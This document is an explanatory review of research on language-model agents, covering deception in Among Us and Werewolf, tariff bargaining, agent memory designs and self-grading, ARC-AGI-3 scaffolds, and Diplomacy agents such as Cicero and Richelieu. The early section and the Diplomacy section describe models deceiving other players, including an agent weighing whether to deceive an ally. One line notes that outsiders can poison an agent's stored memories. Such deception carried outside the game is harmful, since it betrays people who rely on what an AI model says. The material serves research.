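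Vague or noncommittal statements made up 91.2% of deceptive remarks, and false statements only 2.2%. Games with more expulsions contained more vague statements, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But these games probably also had more meetings, which gave players more chances to be vague. The amount of deception did not reliably predict who won. For the crew, expelling players was strongly associated with winning, while holding more discussions made almost no difference.

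Impostors usually won Among Us, while GPT-4.1's werewolves lost every game without the Jester. Neither result shows whether models are better at deceiving or at detecting deception, since the rules may favour one side and the same model played both. Rating the two skills separately, over games against many opponents, would be fairer. Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier work that used a rating of this kind and found that reasoning models were often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Their own study used only one model, so it can't test whether this is true more generally.

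### Bargaining over several years

A negotiator needs the other side to accept a deal and the deal to turn out well. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents negotiated tariffs and shares of trade among six fictional countries over five simulated years. The agents bargained once a year, and the simulation then calculated how much each country could deliver. If an exporter that can ship 60 units has promised 50 to each of two equally important buyers, each buyer gets only 30. An agent's score combined growth, unemployment, inflation, the trade balance and how far the country met its trade targets.

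All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. One was told to reason step by step, and another could also use its memory of the current five-year game. A third, TACTIC, added planning, reflection and a profile of each opponent. The profile estimated how trustworthy and predictable the opponent was and how readily it made concessions. If an opponent delivered less than it had promised in a signed deal, TACTIC lowered its trustworthiness estimate, however friendly the opponent's messages were. The table gives averages over 100 games, which also included a fixed-rule agent.

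| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 57.1 |
| Reasoning and memory | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

In each of these games, one type of agent controlled three countries and its opponent controlled the other three. Kong and colleagues then swapped the countries, so an agent could not do well overall just by getting the stronger ones. They also tested every type against several opponents. TACTIC had the highest score against three of the four other types, but did slightly worse than the agent with memory against the agent that followed fixed rules (63.1 versus 65.4). Its overall lead therefore doesn't come from beating one weak opponent, though its design may suit this simulation unusually well because the same team built both.

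Kong and colleagues also tested whether TACTIC could adapt over 20 consecutive games against the agent that only reasoned step by step. Its score rose from 58.2 in the first three games to 73.2 in the last three. A version without memory between games also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2, perhaps by chance or because the later games were easier. The benefit of remembering earlier games is therefore closer to 8 points than to the full 15-point gain.

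It is harder to say how much of this benefit came from understanding the opponent. In a test that added TACTIC's components one at a time, opponent profiles raised the score from 55.3 to 59.0, but the size of the gain may depend on the order in which components were added. In the 20-game test, TACTIC carried over its profiles together with its other memories and strategic lessons, and it always faced the same opponent with the same countries, so it could have improved by learning which trades the simulation rewards. If the opponent changed after ten games, an agent that relied on its profile should do worse until it revised the profile, while general lessons about trade should remain useful.

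## How an agent turns its interaction records into memory

TACTIC kept profiles of its opponents, the poker agents kept notes in a file, and the Jester in Werewolf could read lessons from earlier games. None of them worked from the full interaction record, which is usually too long and has too many false starts to put back into a prompt. An agent's designer must therefore decide what the agent keeps, what it rewrites, and what it rereads later.

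Luo and colleagues sort the existing designs into stages. They start from the trajectory, the record of one task as a sequence of observations and actions:

$$\tau = \langle (o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_T, a_T) \rangle.$$

Storage keeps trajectories almost unchanged. Reflection turns a single trajectory into a critique or a lesson. Experience, as the term is used here, compares many similar trajectories and extracts rules that take up far less space than the trajectories. The table illustrates all three with an agent that buys cola.

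| Stage | Input | What the agent might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One trajectory | All the emails, orders and deliveries from one purchase |
| Reflection | One trajectory | "I paid this supplier in advance and got nothing. I should have ordered a few cans first." |
| Experience | Many similar trajectories | "Place a small trial order with any new supplier that wants payment in advance." |

The lesson in the second row helps with similar purchases, while the rule in the third can also help with suppliers of crisps or printer paper. One agent can use all the stages together.

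### Storing the record

The simplest store is a chronological list from which the scaffold drops the oldest entries when space runs out. The original *Vending-Bench* worked this way, putting the last 30,000 tokens of history into each prompt. An agent with only this kind of memory loses old entries whether they record a fraud or a routine delivery. A database lets the agent look up specific records, such as every order from one supplier, but someone has to choose the tables in advance.

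Many agents instead store an embedding of each record, a long list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. A search for "cash up front" can then find a record about "payment in advance". Similarity is a poor guide to whether a record is still true, however. As Luo and colleagues point out, outdated information can look just as relevant as current information, so last year's price list may match a question about prices perfectly.

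### The retrieval rule of Generative Agents

*Generative Agents* (2023) introduced a rule that also takes age and importance into account. Its 25 agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, lived in a simulated small town where they went to work, gossiped and planned a Valentine's Day party. Each agent had a memory stream, a list of everything it had observed, with the time it created each entry and the time it last retrieved it. Before the model chose an action, the scaffold scored every entry:

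$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}.$$

The agent scored each memory entry on recency, importance and relevance, each with a weight of 1. Recency was $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the entry, so it halves about every 138 hours. Importance was a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gave when it created the entry, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone out on a date. Relevance was the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. The highest-scoring entries went into the prompt until the context window was full.

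Suppose an agent is deciding whether to order from a supplier that cheated it 200 hours ago and delivered a small order properly 24 hours ago. The agent has retrieved neither memory since. The two memories are equally relevant, and the model has rated the good delivery 0.3 in importance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated, if rated 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.07 |
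| Delivered well | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.99 |
| Cheated, if rated 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.97 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, the agent reads about the fraud in the first case and about the good delivery in the second. The choice of supplier may therefore depend on whether a model rated an event 8 or 9 out of 10 more than a week earlier.

This example leaves out the paper's normalisation, which rescales each component so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. A memory's score therefore also depends on the other memories in the store. If these two memories were the only ones, the fraud would get 0 for recency and 1 for importance, the delivery would get the reverse, and they would tie whichever rating the model had given.

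Recency depends on the time since a memory was last retrieved, so retrieving a memory makes the agent more likely to retrieve it again. Without the normalisation, the fraud memory scores 0.08 higher in the first case. If the agent retrieves only that memory today, its recency returns to 1, and 24 hours later it scores 0.70 higher.

Most memory systems based on retrieval still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

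### Writing conclusions and lessons

Retrieval alone does not lead an agent to draw conclusions from what it has seen. Klaus, a student in the simulated town, was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. With retrieval alone, he chose his neighbour Wolfgang because he had met him most often, although they only ever passed each other in the dormitory. When he had also concluded that he and another student, Maria, both cared about research, he chose Maria.

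To produce such conclusions, the scaffold waited until the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It then showed the model the latest 100 entries and asked for three questions that those entries could answer. It retrieved memories for each question and asked the model to draw insights from them, citing the supporting entries by number. The insights were stored in the memory stream with pointers to those entries, and later reflections could build on them. The procedure did not check whether an insight was true, but a person could follow the pointers to trace a strange belief back to its source.

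In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent reflects on its failed attempts at a task. An evaluator marks each attempt. After a failure, in a further call, the model reads the trajectory and the mark, and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently. The agent reads this lesson on its next attempt at the same task, and usually keeps only the last one to three lessons. In the household game ALFWorld, agents often acted as if they were holding an object they had never picked up. A written lesson can identify the step where this mistake happened, which a mark of "failed" can't.

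The evaluator varied with the task. In ALFWorld, one version was a rule that stopped an attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. For programming, the model wrote its own tests. For trivia questions, the evaluator compared the answer with the correct one, which an agent in ordinary use would not have.

Even when the outcome is marked correctly, the model has to find the right cause. An agent that has lost 90 dollars to a dishonest supplier might write "don't pay new suppliers in advance" or "don't buy cola". Both lessons fit the trajectory, and only further purchases would show which is better.

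### Skills that an agent can run again

Reflexion's lessons are for another attempt at the same task, whereas the agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) keeps what it has learned to use on different tasks. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, and stores skills as short programs, such as one that makes a stone shovel.

GPT-4 proposes a task and writes a program for it, and the scaffold runs the program. If the program fails, GPT-4 tries again with the error message or a report from the game, for example that the agent needs two more planks. The scaffold stores the program only if a separate call to GPT-4 judges from the agent's state that the task is complete. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

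The scaffold indexes each program by an embedding of its description. For each new task, it puts the five most relevant programs into the prompt, and the new program can call them. The agent can therefore build complicated skills from simple ones. Code is also less ambiguous than written advice, which a model may interpret differently on different occasions. But some skills, such as judging whether a supplier is honest, are much harder to write as programs than others, such as making a shovel.

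### Strategies from successes and failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores written strategies for agents that browse websites and repair software. Each strategy has a title, a one-sentence description and about a paragraph of advice. After every task, the model that runs the agent also judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer. If it judges the attempt a success, it writes down why the approach worked. Otherwise, it writes down what caused the failure and how to avoid it. Each attempt produces at most three strategies.

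When a new task arrives, the scaffold uses embeddings to find the most similar past tasks and adds their strategies to the system prompt. The judge is often wrong about whether an attempt succeeded. In one set of shopping tasks it was right 72.7% of the time, so the model treated more than a quarter of the attempts as successes when they had failed, or the reverse. These errors seem to do little harm, because when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, the agent's success rate hardly changed. The basic design adds new strategies to the store but has no step for merging or deleting old ones.

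These strategies are general in form, but each comes from a single attempt, so the basic version of ReasoningBank is closer to reflection than to experience as Luo and colleagues define them. An extended version runs the agent several times on the same task and has the model compare the attempts, which makes it easier to tell what mattered. If an agent sorted the products by price in every successful attempt and in none of the failed ones, sorting probably helped. From one successful attempt alone, the model can't tell the useful steps from the harmless ones.

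### A playbook that grows by small changes

An agent can also keep all its advice in one document and have the model rewrite it after each task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a single rewrite can remove most of the document and make the agent less accurate, a failure they call context collapse. In one run of an earlier system, a rewrite cut the document from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no document.

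Their own system, ACE, never asks the model to rewrite the whole document. It keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has proved helpful or harmful. An entry may contain a strategy, a fact about the task or a common mistake. The work falls to three roles, all of which can run on the same model:

- The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt and notes which entries helped or misled it.
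- The Reflector examines the attempt and extracts lessons. It can use correct answers if there are any, but it can also rely on error messages and other results of the agent's actions.
- The Curator turns the lessons into a small set of new or revised entries.

An ordinary program then merges these entries into the playbook, and another step compares embeddings to remove duplicates. Developers can build the playbook on practice tasks before releasing an agent, or let the agent update it after every task.

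Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long and detailed advice because they can pick out what matters. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* argues nearly the opposite, that compressing memory is often more important than accumulating it. Context rot, the loss of accuracy as a prompt grows, is a reason to compress. However, a long playbook can still be much shorter than the records behind it, and the best length probably depends on the task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's workflow as one of many possible procedures, and has agents improve the procedure as well as the text it produces. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

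### Learning which memories help

Much of the 2026 work on agent memory replaces fixed rules with learned ones. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes agents that learn what to store, when to retrieve it and when to discard it. They learn this through prompting, further training on examples, or reinforcement learning.

In Generative Agents, a memory keeps its first importance rating even if it later leads to bad decisions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, instead give each memory a utility $Q$ that changes with results. The scaffold first finds memories that are similar enough to the new task, then ranks them by

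$$(1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\hat{Q},$$

where the hats mean that both quantities are on a standardised scale and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much past usefulness counts. After the task, the scaffold updates every memory that was in the prompt:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ controls the speed of learning. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. A memory's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a success, then falls to 0.48 if the next task fails.

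MemRL includes a proof that these utilities approach the true expected reward on average, assuming the mix of tasks doesn't change. A supplier that delivers reliably for a year and then starts cheating breaks this assumption. The memory of its good service would lose utility with each bad order, but with $\alpha$ at 0.2, a utility of 1 would fall below 0.5 only after the fourth.

The update also gives the same reward to every memory in the prompt, so a useless note can get a high utility if it often appears alongside a good one. Two later designs evaluate the whole set of memories. *UpliftMem* (2026) values a set by how much it improves the agent's performance. This takes extra runs, because an ordinary run shows only what happened with the memories the agent read. *MemComposer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose which memories to include, how many, and in what order.

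### Maintaining skills and cleaning up memory

Skill libraries have also spread well beyond Minecraft. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as any reusable procedure that an agent can call later, whether code, a workflow or plain instructions. Many current agents keep skills in folders with a SKILL.md file, and coding agents keep general notes in similar files, such as CLAUDE.md.

An agent that has learned to bargain with one drinks wholesaler might record this as a skill for bargaining with all suppliers, so a growing library needs some control over how widely each skill applies. *SkillCommit* (2026) requires evidence from replayed tasks before it adds a skill or extends it to a wider range of cases, which is stricter than Voyager's practice of storing a program after one success. *SkillComposer* (2026) trains a model to create, improve and merge skills, using training examples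 selected by how much they raise the success rate. The paper also describes SkillRL, which combines in-prompt learning with weight learning by updating the skill library and the model's weights together.

Companies now sell services that turn an agent's interaction records into memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews the past sessions of one or more agents and reorganises their memory. Its documentation page *Dreams* explains that agents usually write to memory in small steps, so duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries build up over many sessions. During a dream, Claude reads the memory store and the session transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights. It can find patterns that no single agent would notice, such as a mistake that several agents keep making.

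Reorganising a whole store in this way could cause the kind of loss that ACE was designed to prevent. By default, a dream therefore writes its result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged, so developers can compare the two before they switch. According to Anthropic's technical reference, they can also have the dream overwrite the existing store, but then they need their own copy to recover anything the dream leaves out.

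## What agents learn from their records, and what they learn wrongly

Most of these memory designs raised success rates in their designers' own tests. Such results mean more if the agent faced new tasks, because an agent that retries a task may only need to remember what went wrong last time, while a new task requires a lesson that applies more widely. It also matters how the agent knew which attempts had succeeded. A simulation can report this, but an agent in real use often has to judge for itself.

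### Gains on new tasks

Reflexion's agents wrote lessons for another attempt at the same task, so the gains reported in 2023 were mostly on repeated tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested the method on new tasks. Agents practised for ten rounds in ALFWorld, a simulated online shop and a text game about school science, then attempted new tasks with their memories frozen. Averaged over the three environments and three open models, agents with Reflexion completed 52.9% of the new tasks, compared with 40.6% for ReAct agents without memory. Gemma-4-31B gained 25 points in ALFWorld but almost nothing in the science game.

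In ReasoningBank, the agent attempts a sequence of tasks once each, without seeing later tasks in advance, and adds its lessons to the store after each one. On web tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found gains of 8.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the model's own judgement as the only signal of success. However, tasks on the same website have a lot in common, and the evidence for wider transfer is weaker. On tasks that span several websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 10.3% to 13.8%, a difference of one task out of 29. On unfamiliar kinds of website, the share of individual steps it got right rose from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of tasks with every step right rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

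Zhang and colleagues tested ACE, the playbook system, on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. Without a playbook, the agent averaged 42.4% on the test tasks. With a playbook learned from separate training tasks, it averaged 59.4% if the Reflector could see correct answers and 57.2% if it could not. The answers helped little because the agent could usually tell from running its code whether something had gone wrong.

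Labelling items in company accounts gives no such feedback. When ACE updated its playbook after every question, accuracy on this task rose from 70.7% to 76.7% if it was given the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% if it wasn't. Accuracy also fell with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an older system, when it wasn't given the answers. But on financial calculations, ACE gained 11 points without the answers and 9 with them, perhaps because a model can check a calculation more easily than a label.

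Anti-Persistence, Wang and colleagues' own design, had the highest average in their experiments. It keeps the records of past attempts, writes new advice from them for each task, and discards the advice afterwards. The table compares these results, but its percentages come from different tests, so only the gains within a row are informative.

| Memory design | Tasks | Without memory | With memory | Signal of success |
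|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, 2026 retest | Household, shopping and science simulations | 40.6 | 52.9 | Simulation |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Websites | 40.5 | 48.8 | Model's own judgement |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Software repair | 34.2 | 38.8 | Model's own judgement |
| ACE | Simulated apps | 42.4 | 57.2 | Results of running code |
| ACE | Financial labels | 70.7 | 76.7 | Correct answers |
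| ACE | Financial labels | 70.7 | 67.3 | None that was reliable |
| Anti-Persistence | Household, shopping and science simulations | 40.6 | 59.9 | Simulation |

Advice written with one model can also help another. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, agents produced contexts that lost 4% to 7% less performance than those of earlier methods when moved from a strong model to a weaker one. The method also needed 4.8 times fewer practice runs than ACE.

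### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn without a description of the task. It consists of turn-based puzzle games, and the agent must discover the rules and goal of each one by playing. The score depends on how efficiently the agent learns. People can solve every game.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and scores have risen quickly since. That summer, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 7.8%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out each game's mechanics as logical rules and tracked them in its own shorthand.

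That score depended on the scaffold. The standard scaffold passes on only the notes the model saves during a game. A second scaffold, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets long. The table includes newer scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
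| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Older models improved in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with a more elaborate scaffold, though reportedly on the public games, which developers can study in advance.

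Written notes can still help an agent a great deal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that outlast the context window. With a compressed open model on a single graphics card, the system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this result to many design and training choices together, so it can't be attributed to the files alone.

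ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a game, where completing a level confirms that the agent's approach is working. It does not measure whether lessons from one game help with the next.

In the board game Settlers of Catan, by contrast, a model can know the rules beforehand and still play badly. Players gather and trade resources, build roads and towns, and race to 10 points. In *Agents of Change* (Belle, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), one agent rewrote a second agent's instructions ten times. After each rewrite, the second agent played five games on a small board against a conventional program that searches two moves ahead. The version with the best results then played ten games on the full board.

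Claude 3.7 averaged 7.2 points with its rewritten instructions and 3.7 with the basic prompt. A prompt written by people raised its average only to 4.1. GPT-4o improved from 3.6 to 4.4 and Mistral Large from 3.6 to 3.7. These gains could easily be luck, since the game uses dice and the averages cover only ten games. The points gave the agents a reliable measure of success. However, the rewriting agent could also search the web, so some of Claude's improvement may have come from published strategy advice rather than from its own games.

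In another version, a team of agents wrote the player's code from scratch. The best programs scored between 2.7 and 2.8 points, compared with 2.3 for random moves. Rewriting the instructions worked much better, probably because a capable model still chose every move.

### Losing the details

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could keep only its notes and 99.9% with the adapter, both at the "high" reasoning setting. Much of the difference between the two scaffolds may arise because a model has to choose what to write in its notes before it is clear what it will need later.

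An agent can also lose details long after writing them down. In the context collapse described earlier, a single update removed almost all of the agent's document, and the agent then did worse than with no document. A very short summary may keep a general rule but lose the exceptions that made it safe to follow.

Zhang and colleagues give this as one example from Dynamic Cheatsheet and don't say how often it happens. They argue that any system in which a model rewrites its whole memory runs the same risk. They also describe a slower loss, in which repeated rewriting turns specific advice into generic instructions, such as a reminder to write tests that check whether the code works. ACE avoids both problems by changing entries individually. More detail isn't always better, though, and the team acknowledges that some puzzles need only one reusable rule.

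### Repeating stored mistakes

An agent can keep every detail of its past work and still learn the wrong thing from it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents long sequences of tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Before each task, the scaffold retrieved similar past cases with the agent's answers and put them in the prompt as examples. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

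Xiong and colleagues found that the more a stored case resembled the new task, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored answer is right, but if the answer is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and the scaffold may then store the new answer as another example. A larger memory makes this worse because the scaffold is more likely to find a close match for the agent to copy.

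All three agents started with 100 to 180 stored cases. The table shows the percentage of tasks they got right under four rules for adding more.

| New cases the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that agree with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

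Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, most clearly in driving. To check whether wrong answers were responsible, the team repeated the driving experiment with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. The agent that stored everything fell increasingly behind this corrected version. The agent with the strictest rule started behind its own corrected version but was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

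Outsiders can also tamper with an agent's stored memories, for instance by sending it false information that it then saves.

### When an agent grades its own work

In ReasoningBank, the same model attempts a task, judges whether it succeeded and writes the lesson, so one mistaken belief can affect all three steps. Suppose an agent pays a new supplier in advance and receives a friendly confirmation. If the agent takes the confirmation to mean that the goods are on their way, it will count the purchase as a success. It may then write the lesson "pay new suppliers in advance to get a discount", which a later call to the model will treat as learned from experience.

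How many bad examples get into memory depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as on the judge. Let $m$ be the share of attempts that fail, $a$ the probability that the judge approves a failed attempt, and $b$ the probability that it approves a successful one. If the agent stores only what the judge approves, the share of failures in its memory is

$$\frac{ma}{ma + (1-m)b}.$$

A judge that is right 70% of the time about both failed and successful attempts approves 30% of failures ($a = 0.3$) and 70% of successes ($b = 0.7$). If half of all attempts fail, 30% of those stored as successes are actually failures. If 80% fail, 63% are. A model that judges its own work may also approve more of its failures, because whatever misled it during the task can mislead it again. If $a$ rises to 0.6 while $b$ stays the same and 80% of attempts fail, 77% of the stored successes are failures.

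ReasoningBank does better than this calculation might suggest, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on shopping tasks from 39.0% to 49.7% despite an unreliable judge. This may be partly because it stores general advice, which can be sensible even if the attempt behind it failed, whereas the agents in Xiong and colleagues' experiments had complete answers to copy. Learning from apparent failures also helped, since the success rate was 46.5% when ReasoningBank learned only from apparent successes.

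Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges and found that their errors made little difference to the results as long as the judges were right at least 70% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the team created the errors by reversing correct verdicts at random. Random errors are more likely to cancel out than a real judge's errors, which follow a pattern. A model that consistently approves the same kind of failure will keep storing the same bad lesson.

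Lessons about other people are especially hard to check. The poker agents wrote confident descriptions of their opponents that were about as accurate as chance, and the game gave them no feedback showing this. In MerchantBench, where results arrive late, some agents' memories reinforced their wrong assumptions.

### Outside checks, deletion and raw records

The most direct remedy is to let something other than the model decide whether an attempt succeeded. On AppWorld, running the code helped ACE almost as much as having the correct answers. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the strictest rule for adding cases gave the best results for all three agents. The researchers present this rule as a stand-in for a human reviewer, but they simulated the reviewer by comparing each output with the correct answer. Real reviewers would make mistakes and could not check thousands of cases cheaply.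 For a purchase, counting the cans on delivery would be enough, if the agent waits for the delivery before writing the lesson.

Another remedy is to delete memories that have not helped. Xiong and colleagues removed a case if the agent had used it several times with poor results on average. The next table shows the effect when the same judge decided what to add and what to delete.

| Judge | Deletes poor cases | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
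|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | No | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Correct answers | Yes | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Language model | No | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Language model | Yes | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

Deleting past cases helped every agent when the judge was reliable. Many of the deleted cases looked similar to new tasks but gave little useful guidance. When the judge was a language model, deletion helped one agent slightly and harmed the other two, because the judge sometimes removed good examples.

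Deleting the cases that the scaffold rarely retrieves limits the size of a memory without requiring a judge. This removed between 60% and 85% of the stored cases and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. However, it could also delete a very important record that is rarely needed, such as the only report of a fraud, and the loss would hardly affect average accuracy.

Rules of this kind also worked fairly well when the type of task changed over time. The researchers sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and presented one group after another, and the agents' accuracy stayed close to what they achieved with the tasks mixed together. On the hospital tasks, deleting cases based on past results alone did worse than a rule that also considered how often the scaffold had recently retrieved each case.

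A third remedy is to keep the original records and distrust the lessons drawn from them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents completed 53.5% of new tasks when they retrieved raw records, 49.0% when they retrieved stored lessons, and 49.3% when they had both. All three did better on average than agents without memory, but stored lessons sometimes made performance much worse. With one design that stores general rules, Llama-4-Scout completed 7.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 29.3% without memory. The same design raised Qwen3-Coder-Next from 70.4% to 88.0%.

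Anti-Persistence uses each lesson only once. For each task, it retrieves similar records, then either passes them on unchanged or has the model turn them into a pattern to copy, a plan or a warning. It learns from earlier outcomes which of these four options works best on similar tasks. This choice could account for part of its lead, so Wang and colleagues also compared two versions that both wrote advice for the current task, one of which discarded the advice afterwards while the other stored it. Discarding it was better in all four comparisons, by 28.0 and 12.3 points for Llama-4-Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

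These results seem to conflict with ReasoningBank, whose written strategies beat a system that stored raw records by 6.7 points on web tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But that system kept only records of apparent successes, and the two studies used different models and different ways of writing lessons. Both studies are compatible with the view that lessons help when they fit the task. The ARC Prize competition offers some further support for keeping full records. According to Faisal, the first prize for papers went to a method that lets a model use code to search the complete history of what it saw and did.

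Raw records also contain old mistakes. The hospital and driving agents that kept raw records of every answer got worse. Anti-Persistence at least stores the outcome of each attempt, so the model can treat a failure as a warning rather than an example to follow.

A bad lesson can also return after it is deleted, through a process that Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. Suppose an agent has stopped ordering cola, and a developer deletes the note "cola doesn't sell" from its memory. The sales records still show months with no cola sold, so the model may write the same note again when it next looks for lessons in them. Wang and colleagues found that flawed lessons tended to follow earlier flawed ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Anti-Persistence would not prevent the error from returning, because the misleading records remain. To correct it, the agent would have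 to order some cola, or someone would have to tell it why none had sold.

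## The Diplomacy experiments, where one agent does all three

An agent that plays Diplomacy has to plan several turns ahead, work out what six other players want, and remember which of them kept their word. The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, and each player controls one of seven great powers. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player can keep one army or fleet for each centre held. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, then write down their orders and reveal them all at once. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another player's. Two units of equal strength block each other, so most attacks on a defended province need support. Promises are not binding, so a player who has promised support can attack instead. The first player to hold 18 centres wins, and if nobody does, the survivors draw. In the no-press version,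 players cannot negotiate and can judge each other's intentions only from their moves.

### Cicero

Meta's Cicero reached human level in the full game in 2022. A planning system chose its moves and a separate language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote its messages, so it wasn't an LLM agent in the sense used here. Both the planning system and the language model relied heavily on records of human games. Cicero's developers tried to keep its messages in line with the moves it was planning. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, says there was a good strategic reason for this, because a player caught lying will find it harder to get support later.

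Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication, according to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025). A high win rate in Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence that an agent is good at reading or persuading people.

### One turn of Richelieu

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the whole job to a language model and uses no records of human games. Suppose its agent, also called Richelieu, plays Germany, and France has just offered to keep its armies out of Burgundy, a French province on the German border.

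Before it replies, the model assesses which countries are enemies or possible allies and what each is trying to do. For example, it may conclude from the position of the French armies that France wants to take Munich. It then proposes a sub-goal, such as containing France. Guan and colleagues added this step because language models tended to favor short-term gains and might, for instance, let a distant country grow too strong. Next, the scaffold retrieves past turns with a similar position and sub-goal. Each comes with a rating of how well the sub-goal worked, and a low rating prompts the model to revise its plan.

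During the negotiation, the model considers whether France is lying, what France really wants, whether it is an enemy, and whether Germany should deceive it or change their relationship. The model judges whether an offer is honest mainly by comparing the offer with the intention it has already inferred. It also considers similar past cases and a score for the player's honesty so far. If the model believes France wants Munich, the offer about Burgundy will look false. Relying on the inferred intention helps when the inference is right, but when it is wrong, the model can mistake an honest offer for a trick.

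After the talks, the model chooses its orders. The scaffold records the position, the sub-goal, the messages and every player's orders. It later rates the sub-goal by what followed and updates France's honesty score by comparing France's messages with its orders.

### Self-play and the contribution of each part

Richelieu fills its memory through self-play, in which copies of the agent control all seven countries and every game adds new cases. The model's weights stay the same. With GPT-4, self-play raised Richelieu's win rate from 1.5 percentage points below Cicero's to about 0.7 above it. With Llama 3, the win rate rose from 2.3 points below Cicero's to almost equal. The gains then levelled off. Guan and colleagues explain that later games bring fewer new experiences, and that a large memory may return several nearly identical cases, which add little information beyond what one of them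 provides.

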